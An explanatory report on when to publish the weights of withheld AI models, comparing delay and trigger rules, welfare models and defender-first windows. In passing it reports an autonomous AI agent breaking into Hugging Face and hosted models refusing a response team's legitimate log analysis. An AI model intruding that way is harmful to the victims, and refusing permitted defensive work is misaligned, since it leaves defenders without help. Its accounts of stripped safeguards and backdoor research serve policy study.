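# When to open the weights of a withheld AI model: fixed delays, successor triggers and evidence-based triggers

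## Open weights, hosted access and the rules for waiting

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, even for a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review.

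A developer offers hosted access when it keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model). If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases that developers call "open" leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

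Developers who withhold a model's weights but plan to publish them later need a rule for when to do so. Özcan and colleagues looked at the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums and found no common standard for when to open an advanced model. One company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### What a developer gives up

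A user who has the weights can run the model locally without sending data to anyone, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), compress it to fit cheaper hardware, merge it with other models and share the result. Each month of delay postpones these benefits for hospitals and banks with confidential data, researchers who need to look inside a model, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect.

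Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. They can trivially switch off any filter that runs alongside it, and they can fine-tune away the refusals that training put in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most misusers won't have to do this themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, notes that one competent team can strip a model of its safeguards and repost it for everybody else.

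A host, by contrast, can monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month. If someone finds a comparable flaw in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it.

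The contrast between hosted access and open weights is not absolute. Tse and colleagues mention that customers can sometimes override hosted safeguards through the fine-tuning services that hosts themselves sell. Published weights, meanwhile, are of little use to someone who cannot run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the graphics processors for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally at $200,000 or more, although renting is cheaper at first. Download sites can also take a model down, though this does not affect copies that people have already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such removal a significant barrier to casual misusers.

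### Waiting as an option

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot undo a release. It may therefore have good reason to wait even if it expects release to do more good than harm, so when to release is a separate decision from whether to release.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer sees a 20% chance that its model would be dangerous if released openly. Publishing a harmless model brings society 100 units of benefit, and publishing a dangerous one does 300 units of harm. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. Suppose also that waiting six months loses 10 units of benefit but reveals with certainty whether the model is dangerous. The developer then publishes only if the model is harmless, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. If waiting would expose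 a dangerous model only half the time, the value is 80 − 30 − 10 = 40. If waiting reveals nothing, the developer publishes anyway, and the value is 80 − 60 − 10 = 10, which is less than the 20 from publishing today.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that waiting exposes the danger, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *c* the loss from the delay. Waiting is better than publishing immediately when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, assuming that harmless models never fail the check. *L* is usually much smaller with hosted access because the developer can withdraw the model if problems appear. A hosted launch can therefore reasonably go ahead on weaker evidence than publishing weights would require.

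Quasi-option value is economists' term for the extra value of keeping a choice open while information arrives. The idea comes from environmental economics, where the irreversible step might be flooding a valley. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) cites Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper for the view that the concept applies more widely, because it depends only on uncertainty, information and irreversibility. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, draws on work on business investment to make a similar point, that a firm facing an irreversible step and uncertain payoffs should generally require more than a positive expected value. It also repeats a caution that a postponed decision counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a bounded downside in the meantime, and a meaningful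 decision to make at the end.

Two of those requirements may not hold for a withheld model. The developer has no meaningful decision to make at the end of the wait if it has examined nothing in the meantime, or has promised to publish on a set date whatever it finds; in the formula, *q* is then zero or effectively zero. And the downside is bounded only while the weights remain secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Weights can also leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), those of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release, while the developer was still planning to publish them.

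*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies in a mathematical model of social welfare. The model represents irreversibility as a one-time loss, which includes only losses that occur because copies can't be recalled. It separately counts ordinary misuse, which continues month after month, and so avoids counting the same harm twice. The model also allows for one-time losses from hosted systems, for instance when an intruder compromises the provider or a government captures it.

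### Marginal risk

The size of *L* depends heavily on what people could already do without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. In its six-step procedure, the analyst first names a specific threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. Next, the analyst gives evidence that open models add to that risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

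Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the analyses were incomplete. They also did two trial assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models let non-experts do what had previously taken some skill with Photoshop.

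The verdict on software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and is too old to apply to current models. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned.

Marginal risk is useful to a developer that is waiting because it can change while the weights stay the same. A model that would have added a great deal of risk in January may add little in December, because by then anyone can download something as good or defenders have used the time to prepare. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that the same capability can pose an acceptable or unacceptable risk, depending on how resilient society is at the time of release. Marginal risk can also rise, because further training and better ways of prompting a model to reason can make an old model much more capable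 than advertised.

Marginal risk alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework cannot weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and cannot deal with harms that nobody has thought of. The baseline also rises with each release, because whatever the release makes possible becomes part of what people "could already do" when the next developer measures marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can compound into a substantial total. For example, ten releases that each raise the overall risk by 5% together raise it by 63%.

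### Release lag and capability lag

People who ask how far open models are "behind" may mean either of two durations. One is release lag, the time between a single model's first hosted release, or its announcement, and the publication of its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, a release lag of 14 days from the announcement.

Capability lag belongs to the field as a whole. It is the time between a closed model reaching some level and the first open-weight model reaching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, computes it as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the date on which an open model with a given score came out and *T* is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. (Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months.)

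The capability lag and the release lag can differ widely. Suppose one firm offers a model through hosted access in January, a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model in May, and the first firm publishes its own weights the following January. The capability lag is four months and the firm's release lag is twelve. For the last eight of those months, the firm was withholding its weights while people could already get equally capable ones elsewhere. The two lags are equal only if the withheld model's weights are the first open ones at that level of capability.

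A developer sets its own release lag and can keep a promise about it without outside help, but a promise tied to the capability lag depends on what competitors do and on someone measuring that lag.

### What "staged release" no longer tells you

Developers and policy documents often call a plan to wait "staged release", but the meaning of the phrase has changed since 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, used it for publishing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-2 from the smallest version to the largest, with time in between to study the risks. In 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* used it for any gradual release over a predetermined time, including hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as release to progressively larger groups. The forum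 post *Staged release* criticizes the term for having no precise definition for hosted models, where it may mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a small number of users, or adding full functions later.

In the 2019 sense of "staged release", each stage was an irreversible publication of a smaller model. In the newer senses, the developer can reverse every stage except a final release of the weights. Many plans have no such final stage, so a developer can keep a promise of "staged release" without ever opening the weights.

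### The six parts of a release rule

Outsiders can hold a developer to a rule only if the rule specifies six things. The table applies these to a made-up but fairly typical promise: "We will publish the weights a year after launch, barring serious safety problems."

| Part | What it settles | In the sample promise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | When the clock begins: the end of training, the announcement, the first outside access or general availability | "Launch", which could mean a preview for a few partners |
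| Condition | What must be true before the weights come out | A year has passed |
| Measurement | How anyone finds out whether the condition holds | A calendar |
| Decision-maker | Whose finding counts | The developer, by default |
| Permission or duty | Whether the developer may publish or must | A duty, going by "will" |
| Stop | What can still halt publication, and for how long | "Serious safety problems", with no definition and no named judge |

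A condition is easily confused with its measurement. "Open models have caught up" is a condition, and a score on a particular benchmark is one way to measure it. Another benchmark might give a date months earlier or later. No single measurement of capability will suit every model, either. Commey calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but "an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can warrant different treatment. Attackers may find a substitute for one more easily, or defenders may take longer to put it to use.

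A developer that is permitted but not required to release the weights after a wait can keep waiting indefinitely, so researchers and businesses cannot plan around the release. A duty to release lets them plan, but it removes the decision at the end of the wait, which was the reason for waiting. A duty therefore needs a rule for stopping a release. Tse and colleagues would have the developer suspend or postpone release until a re-evaluation whenever a model crosses a "red line", their term for an unacceptable outcome in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer has to apply such a rule before publication, because afterwards there is no release left to suspend.

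Five rules are on offer, and the six parts serve to compare them:

- Under a fixed period, the developer publishes the weights once a set time has passed.
- Under a successor trigger, it publishes them once it has released a stronger model.
- Under a catch-up trigger, it publishes them once open-weight models that people can already download match the withheld one.
- Under a clean-record trigger, it publishes them after a period of hosted use without serious incidents.
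- Under an evidence-based trigger, it publishes them once direct tests of the weights, with the safeguards removed, show an acceptable risk.

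## What a delay has to achieve

All five rules make people wait for the weights, and each month of waiting does some harm. A delay can make up for that harm in three ways. It can keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it, give defenders time to fix software or otherwise prepare, and let the developer and outside researchers find out what the model can do. In the earlier formula, *q* measured the last of these benefits.

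Time alone doesn't guarantee any of these. A delay doesn't hinder attackers who already have an equally good model. It doesn't help defenders prepare if they can't use the withheld model or have no staff to act on what it finds. And people will learn about the model during the delay only if someone tests it.

### Who finds a substitute first

Commey starts from the point that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the same capability. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, buy hosted access through an intermediary or use a competitor's release. Defenders such as volunteer software maintainers and small organisations often lack these routes. Opportunistic attackers make little effort to find a substitute and become dangerous mainly when a public release makes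 the capability easy to get.

In the model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If that rate is λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years.

The model then adds up the time each group has the capability, discounting later years at a rate ρ. While the developer withholds the weights, a group whose substitutes arrive at rate λ still gets a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the access time it would have had with immediate publication. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, that share is 73% for the attackers and 67% for the defenders, so withholding takes more access from the defenders than from the attackers. Commey calls this access inversion, and it happens exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

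A regulator may care more about who has the capability on a particular date. Publication raises a group's chance of having it at time *t* by e^(−λ*t*), the chance that the group would not have found a substitute by then. After one year this is 0.39 for the attackers and 0.50 for the defenders. The result reverses if attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ = 0.2 per year and defenders at λ = 1.5, because publication then raises the attackers' chance after one year by 3.7 times as much as the defenders'. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full amount in either case, because hardly any of them would have found a substitute.

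Access inversion is thus not enough to justify publication. In a simplified version of the model, Commey calculates how fast attackers must find substitutes before publishing does more good than withholding. Let θ be the net loss from publishing when attackers have no other route, as a share of all the harm that sophisticated attackers would do with permanent access. The threshold rate is then ρθ/(1 − θ). If θ is 0.5, publishing is better once attackers take less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, the average must be less than about four months. If casual misuse or irreversible losses are large enough to bring θ to 1 or above, publishing is never better, however fast attackers find substitutes.

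### Whether defenders finish in time

A developer can try to get around access inversion by giving selected defenders the model first and publishing the weights later. This early access gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Let μ be the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish deploying, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability of success is

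μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers, given unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The table gives the result for two of Commey's cases and, in the middle row, for a case where attackers need only four months.

| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Six-month window | One-year window | Unlimited window |
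|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 4 months (λ = 3) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Lengthening the window soon stops helping much. In the first row, a second six months adds about 0.1 to the chance of success, and all the time after that adds only 0.02. In the last row, a developer that waited forever would still fail eight times out of nine, but faster deployment would help.

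The middle row uses four months because that is Epoch AI's average for how long open models take to catch up. This is only a rough guide to λ, because an attacker with stolen weights doesn't have to wait for an open release, and one without the hardware or skill to run an open model may need much longer.

### Four policies compared

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate publication with default safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. At the baseline values, the defender-first window does best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with default safeguards. Its best length is 1.72 years, much longer than the defenders' head start alone would justify, because waiting also postpones casual misuse and irreversible losses. Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation, since the comparison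 allowed no window longer than two years.

Commey varied thirteen inputs together to test how much the ranking depends on them, and recorded the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%.

Commey spread the combinations evenly across ranges he or she chose, without data on which parts of those ranges are more likely, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best at only 7.7% of the points when Commey narrowed the ranges, but at 32.3% when the ranges were wider, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%. Many wins are also narrow. Commey counts 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins as near ties.

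Safeguarded publication does well partly because Commey assumes that, at baseline, safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse once the weights are public, even though sophisticated attackers remove them. If someone soon reposts a version without safeguards, the true figure could be far lower, and controlled access would compare more favourably.

### Assumptions and missing measurements

The model makes four main assumptions. The developer can commit to its announced policy and date. The chance of finding a substitute stays constant, and attackers and defenders find theirs independently. A substitute is either adequate or useless. Social welfare is the sum of expected benefits and harms over time plus a one-time loss from a catastrophe, so the analyst has to supply the size of that loss.

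The second assumption is the least realistic for AI. A leak or a strong open release gives attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day, so the chance of getting one jumps suddenly. The window formula also leaves out faulty fixes, uneven deployment and leaks by the selected defenders, all of which would make a head start less likely.

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured:

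- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long it takes different kinds of defenders to get one they may legally use, and at what cost
- how long defenders take to get from access to tested, deployed protection
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from letting more defenders take part, and whether the capability converts more cheaply into attack or defence
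- how often hosts block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material on their own systems

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own servers. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause of the break-in. The incident shows that a defender can have access to a hosted model and still be unable to use it when it matters, though it doesn't establish how often hosts refuse such work.

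### What deadlines do to defenders

Software security has long faced a version of this timing problem. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor in private and publishes the details later, by convention after 90 days. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this delay as set by a planner acting for society, after which the vendor decides when to release a patch.

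Left alone, the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, so the planner shortens the protected period to get the vendor to patch sooner. A longer period also doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner can shorten the period further, although this may leave the remaining users worse off. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which used records from the disclosure centre CERT and the security site SecurityFocus, found that disclosure does speed up patches.

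In Commey's model, by contrast, defenders deploy at the same speed, μ, whatever the deadline. If Arora and colleagues are right about vendors, a developer that announces an early and credible publication date may raise μ, and a distant date may lower it. The comparison is limited, because a software flaw usually has one vendor, who can remove it with one patch, while a model that is good at finding flaws threatens thousands of programs at once. Many of their maintainers are volunteers who never agreed to a deadline and may not know about it.

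### Waiting for defences instead of a date

A developer could instead promise to publish the weights once specific defences are in place. Commey suggests tying a defender-first window, in which defenders get access before everyone else, to tested patches, protected assets, coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on, and support for organisations that could not otherwise ship a fix. The developer would then be checking directly whether the delay had achieved its purpose.

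*Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post, proposes a general rule of this kind with no deadline at all:

1. Evaluators test the model with everything its future users would have, including fine-tuning, added tools and access to the best proprietary models.
2. They disclose any serious new harm that the model makes possible.
3. The developer works with governments and companies until society can withstand everyone having the model. For phishing, this might mean a free and reliable detection tool. For engineered pathogens, it might mean closing DNA suppliers that refuse to screen their orders.
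4. Someone certifies that the defences are in place, and the developer may then publish.

A harmless model would pass at once, and a model that enabled an attack with no possible defence would never pass. The rule therefore doesn't require people to agree beforehand on how dangerous open models will become.

The forum proposal's main weakness is that it sets no deadline. A software vendor knows that the flaw will become public on a set day, but here the companies that need to improve their defences can put off the work indefinitely, and the only result is that the model stays private. The post's author recognises this and suggests fining companies that neglect the work. Companies that compete with the developer might even gain from the delay.

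A commenter on the post predicted that the rule would amount to a ban, because the list of possible harms is endless, small developers could not afford the tests, and nobody has a reason to issue the certificate. The author replied that the rule could apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That would exempt small developers but doesn't answer the other two objections. The post also has question marks in place of the certifier's name, so it lacks one of the six parts of a release rule.

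The author only about half endorses the proposal, mainly because they doubt that evaluators can foresee every harm. The published model might be harmless at first but become dangerous when combined with a stronger proprietary model released a few months later. Defences that were adequate at publication would then no longer be enough, and nobody could recall the weights.

### How fast defenders shipped fixes in 2026

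In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to lead to a general hosted release, not to open weights. But it did give defenders a period of access before the public, and Anthropic published figures on the results.

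Organisations that own their code fixed vulnerabilities quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox version while testing the model. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, and its security fixes rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own software.

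Open-source projects were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said patches took two weeks on average, but that average can hardly describe the 455 bugs still open. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

The backlog of unpatched bugs then tripled, from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November, even though the share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs of all severities by 22 May, and 97 of them had patches, according to figures quoted at the time by Openwall (2026), a security site. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

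These figures allow a crude estimate of μ. If the backlog grew steadily, maintainers produced 532 patches in just over five months from an average backlog of about 3,000 bugs, a rate of roughly 0.4 a year. With Commey's baseline λ of 0.95, a one-year window would then have about a 0.22 probability of success, compared with 0.70 in the first row of the table. For a company that needs a month on average (μ = 12), even a six-month window would have a probability of about 0.93. The estimate for open-source projects is probably somewhat low, since the backlog includes late reports and bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Even so, the two kinds of defender differ too much for a single window to suit both.

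Anthropic counts a bug as patched when the maintainers release a fix, but notes that users may not have installed it. A rule based on "patches shipped" could therefore be satisfied while most computers remain exposed, and one based on "assets covered" would need data that the dashboard doesn't contain.

Published counts of the patches differ. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 patches out of 37,966 findings, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference between 217 and 629 to two sets of records. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported bug for which maintainers have since released a fix. The 37,966 are all the candidates that Anthropic's models have produced. Outside security firms have reviewed only 6,376 of these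 candidates, and most of the 37,966 have never reached a maintainer. Maintainers have therefore fixed 0.6% or 12% of the bugs, depending on which figures are used. A developer that promises to release the weights at "80% fixed" needs to specify which fixes and which bugs it will count.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, but some of its criticism concerns the reports themselves. It says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, and confirmed six, all of low severity. Invalid reports take up the time that a defender-first window is supposed to provide. VulnCheck blames Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects, which it says shifts the work of checking reports to the maintainers. The scanner does send proposed fixes with its reports, according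 to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026).

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had overstated the danger. But the number could be low because the fixes arrived in time, and it excludes the thousands of bugs whose details remain secret.

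The public record mostly covers the slow, open-source side of the programme, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without telling anyone. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details behind them. Anthropic's ledger partly meets this objection by including a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding, so that anyone can later check that the published details match what Anthropic recorded at the time. The fingerprints cannot show whether the fixes reached users.

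### The case against any lag

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, Brooks argues that open models should not have to trail closed ones at all. If the best models are always closed, every business, researcher and public agency must rent them from a few firms on those firms' terms, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism". Users could not inspect these models for hidden faults or adapt them freely, and would have to trust the provider to keep their data private.

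Brooks also considers the evidence of danger too weak to justify such a drawback. In August 2025 experts disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI and about AI's effect on cyberattacks and pandemics, and Brooks judged that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. Banks can also reduce the risk by blocking fraudulent payments, and suppliers can do so by controlling the ingredients of weapons. Brooks would therefore allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

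The evidence on cyberattacks has changed since then. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The argument from uncertainty is now weaker for cyberattacks, though it may still hold for dangers with less direct evidence. Requiring confident evidence before restricting access is also a particular problem with open weights, because the evidence may arrive after publication. Brooks accepts that developers may be unable to withdraw an open model, and that closed access measurably lowers some risks.

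Brooks would accept a duty to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document the decision. These steps take time, so Brooks's position allows some delay in practice. The remaining disagreement is about who has the burden of proof when the evaluations are inconclusive. Brooks would let the developer publish by default, whereas the forum proposal would require it to keep the weights private until someone has shown that the defences work.

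The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. Even if a developer keeps its promise to release each model's weights after a year, people who depend on open weights will always be a year behind if it also releases a better hosted model every few months. Commey adds that withholding brings a developer subscription revenue, usage data and dependent customers whether or not it gives defenders more time. Such a developer may prefer a longer delay than is good for society. Another may release weights too early in order to undercut a competitor, because outsiders bear most of the harm from misuse.

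## Opening after a fixed period

The simplest release rule sets a starting event and a delay. For example, the developer might publish the weights six months after announcing the model. Nobody has to measure what the model can do or judge how dangerous it is, so people can only disagree about which event starts the delay and how long it should last.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, starts using it in-house in February, lets a few partners try it in March, announces it in April and opens hosted access to everyone in July. The table shows when a six-month rule would require the developer to open the weights.

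| Starting event | Date | Weights due | Can outsiders see it? | How the developer can move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 January | 1 July | No | Count later fine-tuning as part of training |
| First internal use | 1 February | 1 August | No | Call early use "testing" |
| First outside access | 1 March | 1 September | Only the partners, who may have agreed to secrecy | Keep the model in-house for longer |
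| Announcement | 1 April | 1 October | Yes | Say nothing while partners use the model |
| General hosted access | 1 July | 1 January | Yes | Keep calling the service a preview |

The due dates are up to six months apart. If the fixed period starts at the end of training, the weights come out on the day the public first gets hosted access, so nobody learns from general use before the irreversible release.

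Developers can use a model internally well before the public hears of it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese developer's launch post for its largest model, mentions that late in development an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising low-level chip code. A fixed period counted from first internal use would already have begun, but only Moonshot could have said when. Partner access causes a similar problem. Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview would have started a period counted from first outside access, but not one counted from general availability.

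When the fixed period should start depends on its purpose. If it is meant to give selected defenders a head start, it should start when they receive the model. If it is meant to let the developer learn from ordinary use, it should start at general hosted access. But if the period starts at a late event, the developer can keep the weights closed for longer by postponing that event. A rule can limit this by adding a second deadline counted from an earlier event, for example "six months after general access or nine months after the announcement, whichever comes first".

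The Business Source License, a software licence from the database company MariaDB, has a two-part limit of this kind. Anyone can read and modify the code from the start, but using it in a live product may require payment. Under MariaDB's *Business Source License 1.1* (2017), each version of the code becomes open source on a "Change Date" chosen by the licensor or four years after that version's first public distribution, whichever comes first. Directus' *Business Source License 1.1* sets the date at three years from release. MariaDB's *Business Source License 1.0* (2016) gave one product, MaxScale 2.0, a fixed date of 1 January 2019.

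The four years apply to "a specific version". In *Question about the Business Source License 1.1*, ianbutler quotes MariaDB's advice to adopters that each new major version of its own software gets a new Change Date. Hosted AI models change too, often under the same name. If every update restarted a single clock, a developer that updated its model each month would never have to publish anything. A separate clock for each version avoids this, although the newest published version will always be as old as the waiting period.

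A developer can avoid arguments about which event starts the delay by naming a calendar date for the release. Moonshot opened hosted access to K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. It published them on the 27th, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Moonshot also announced K3 on 16 July, so the release lag is eleven days from either event.

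The time between a model's announcement and the release of its weights has varied widely. Commey counts 264 days for the largest version of GPT-2 and zero for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.

Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the point at which a given group of users can run it. For K3, the last two may be far apart. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot AI recommends running them on 64 or more linked AI chips, so a small hospital could download K3 on 27 July and still be unable to run it.

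### What the periods were meant to buy

Moonshot said in its launch post that it was using the eleven days to settle technical details with the companies that would host K3 and the maintainers of the open-source software that would run it. It gave no safety reason for the wait. Moonshot had a commercial reason to keep the wait short. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Open weights would let other companies serve those customers.

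Eleven days would do little for defenders. At Commey's baseline speed, selected defenders take 4.8 months on average to deploy protection. The chance that a given defender finishes within eleven days is therefore about 7%, even before allowing for attackers who get there first. Independent researchers could not use the time to examine the model's internals either, because outsiders could not inspect, modify or run K3 themselves until the weights were out, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out at the launch.

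Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a short fixed period with a different purpose. A company that releases a frontier model would keep it private but have to publish a small "analog", with 0.5–5% as many parameters, one to three months after deployment. The company would train the analog on the same data as the original, then train it to imitate the original (distillation).

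The lag gives the company time to add safeguards to the full model and look for dangerous behaviour before a closely related model becomes public. The three-month limit gives safety researchers the analog early enough for their findings to influence oversight of the original. Upadhyay and colleagues argue for this range but do not calculate it. Their definitions don't specify what counts as "deployment", so a company could claim that a preview for partners doesn't qualify.

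A lag this short is easier to defend for an analog than for the full model, because the analog is supposed to be much weaker. But the cap on an analog's size is a percentage of the original's, so a larger model can have a larger analog. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its analog could have 14 to 140 billion, and the upper end is larger than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The paper's cost estimate of $92,759 is for an analog with 8 billion parameters, which would be too small to qualify as one for K3.

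It is also uncertain how much researchers could learn about the original from its analog. In one experiment that the proposal cites, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in several models. They suppressed the behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters by adjusting its internal activity, then transferred the adjustment to models three and six times as large. The trigger had worked almost every time in these larger models, but after the adjustment it worked less than 5% of the time. Another experiment transferred such adjustments to a model eight times as large. An analog, however, would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original.

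The 90-day norm for disclosing software vulnerabilities is meant to make vendors fix flaws faster. Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws, gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix and then allows 30 days for users to install it. Willis (2021), writing for the team, lists shortening the time between a report and an available fix as the policy's first goal. The 90-day period spread by convention, and Bitdefender attributes its wide use mainly to Google's example.

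There is some evidence that the deadline works. Project Zero (2019) reports that one vendor's responses to bugs in the same product became 40% faster over seven years, and that another vendor doubled the regularity of its security updates in response to the policy. Vendors may have improved for other reasons, but the study of CERT and SecurityFocus records described earlier also found that disclosure speeds up patches.

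The Business Source License gives the licensor time to earn money. MaxScale 2.0, for example, was free for production use only with fewer than three database servers. The licence gives no reason for the four-year maximum. It is a limited guide for AI developers because it restricts only the use of the code, which is public throughout. Outsiders can look for faults from the first day, which they cannot do with withheld weights.

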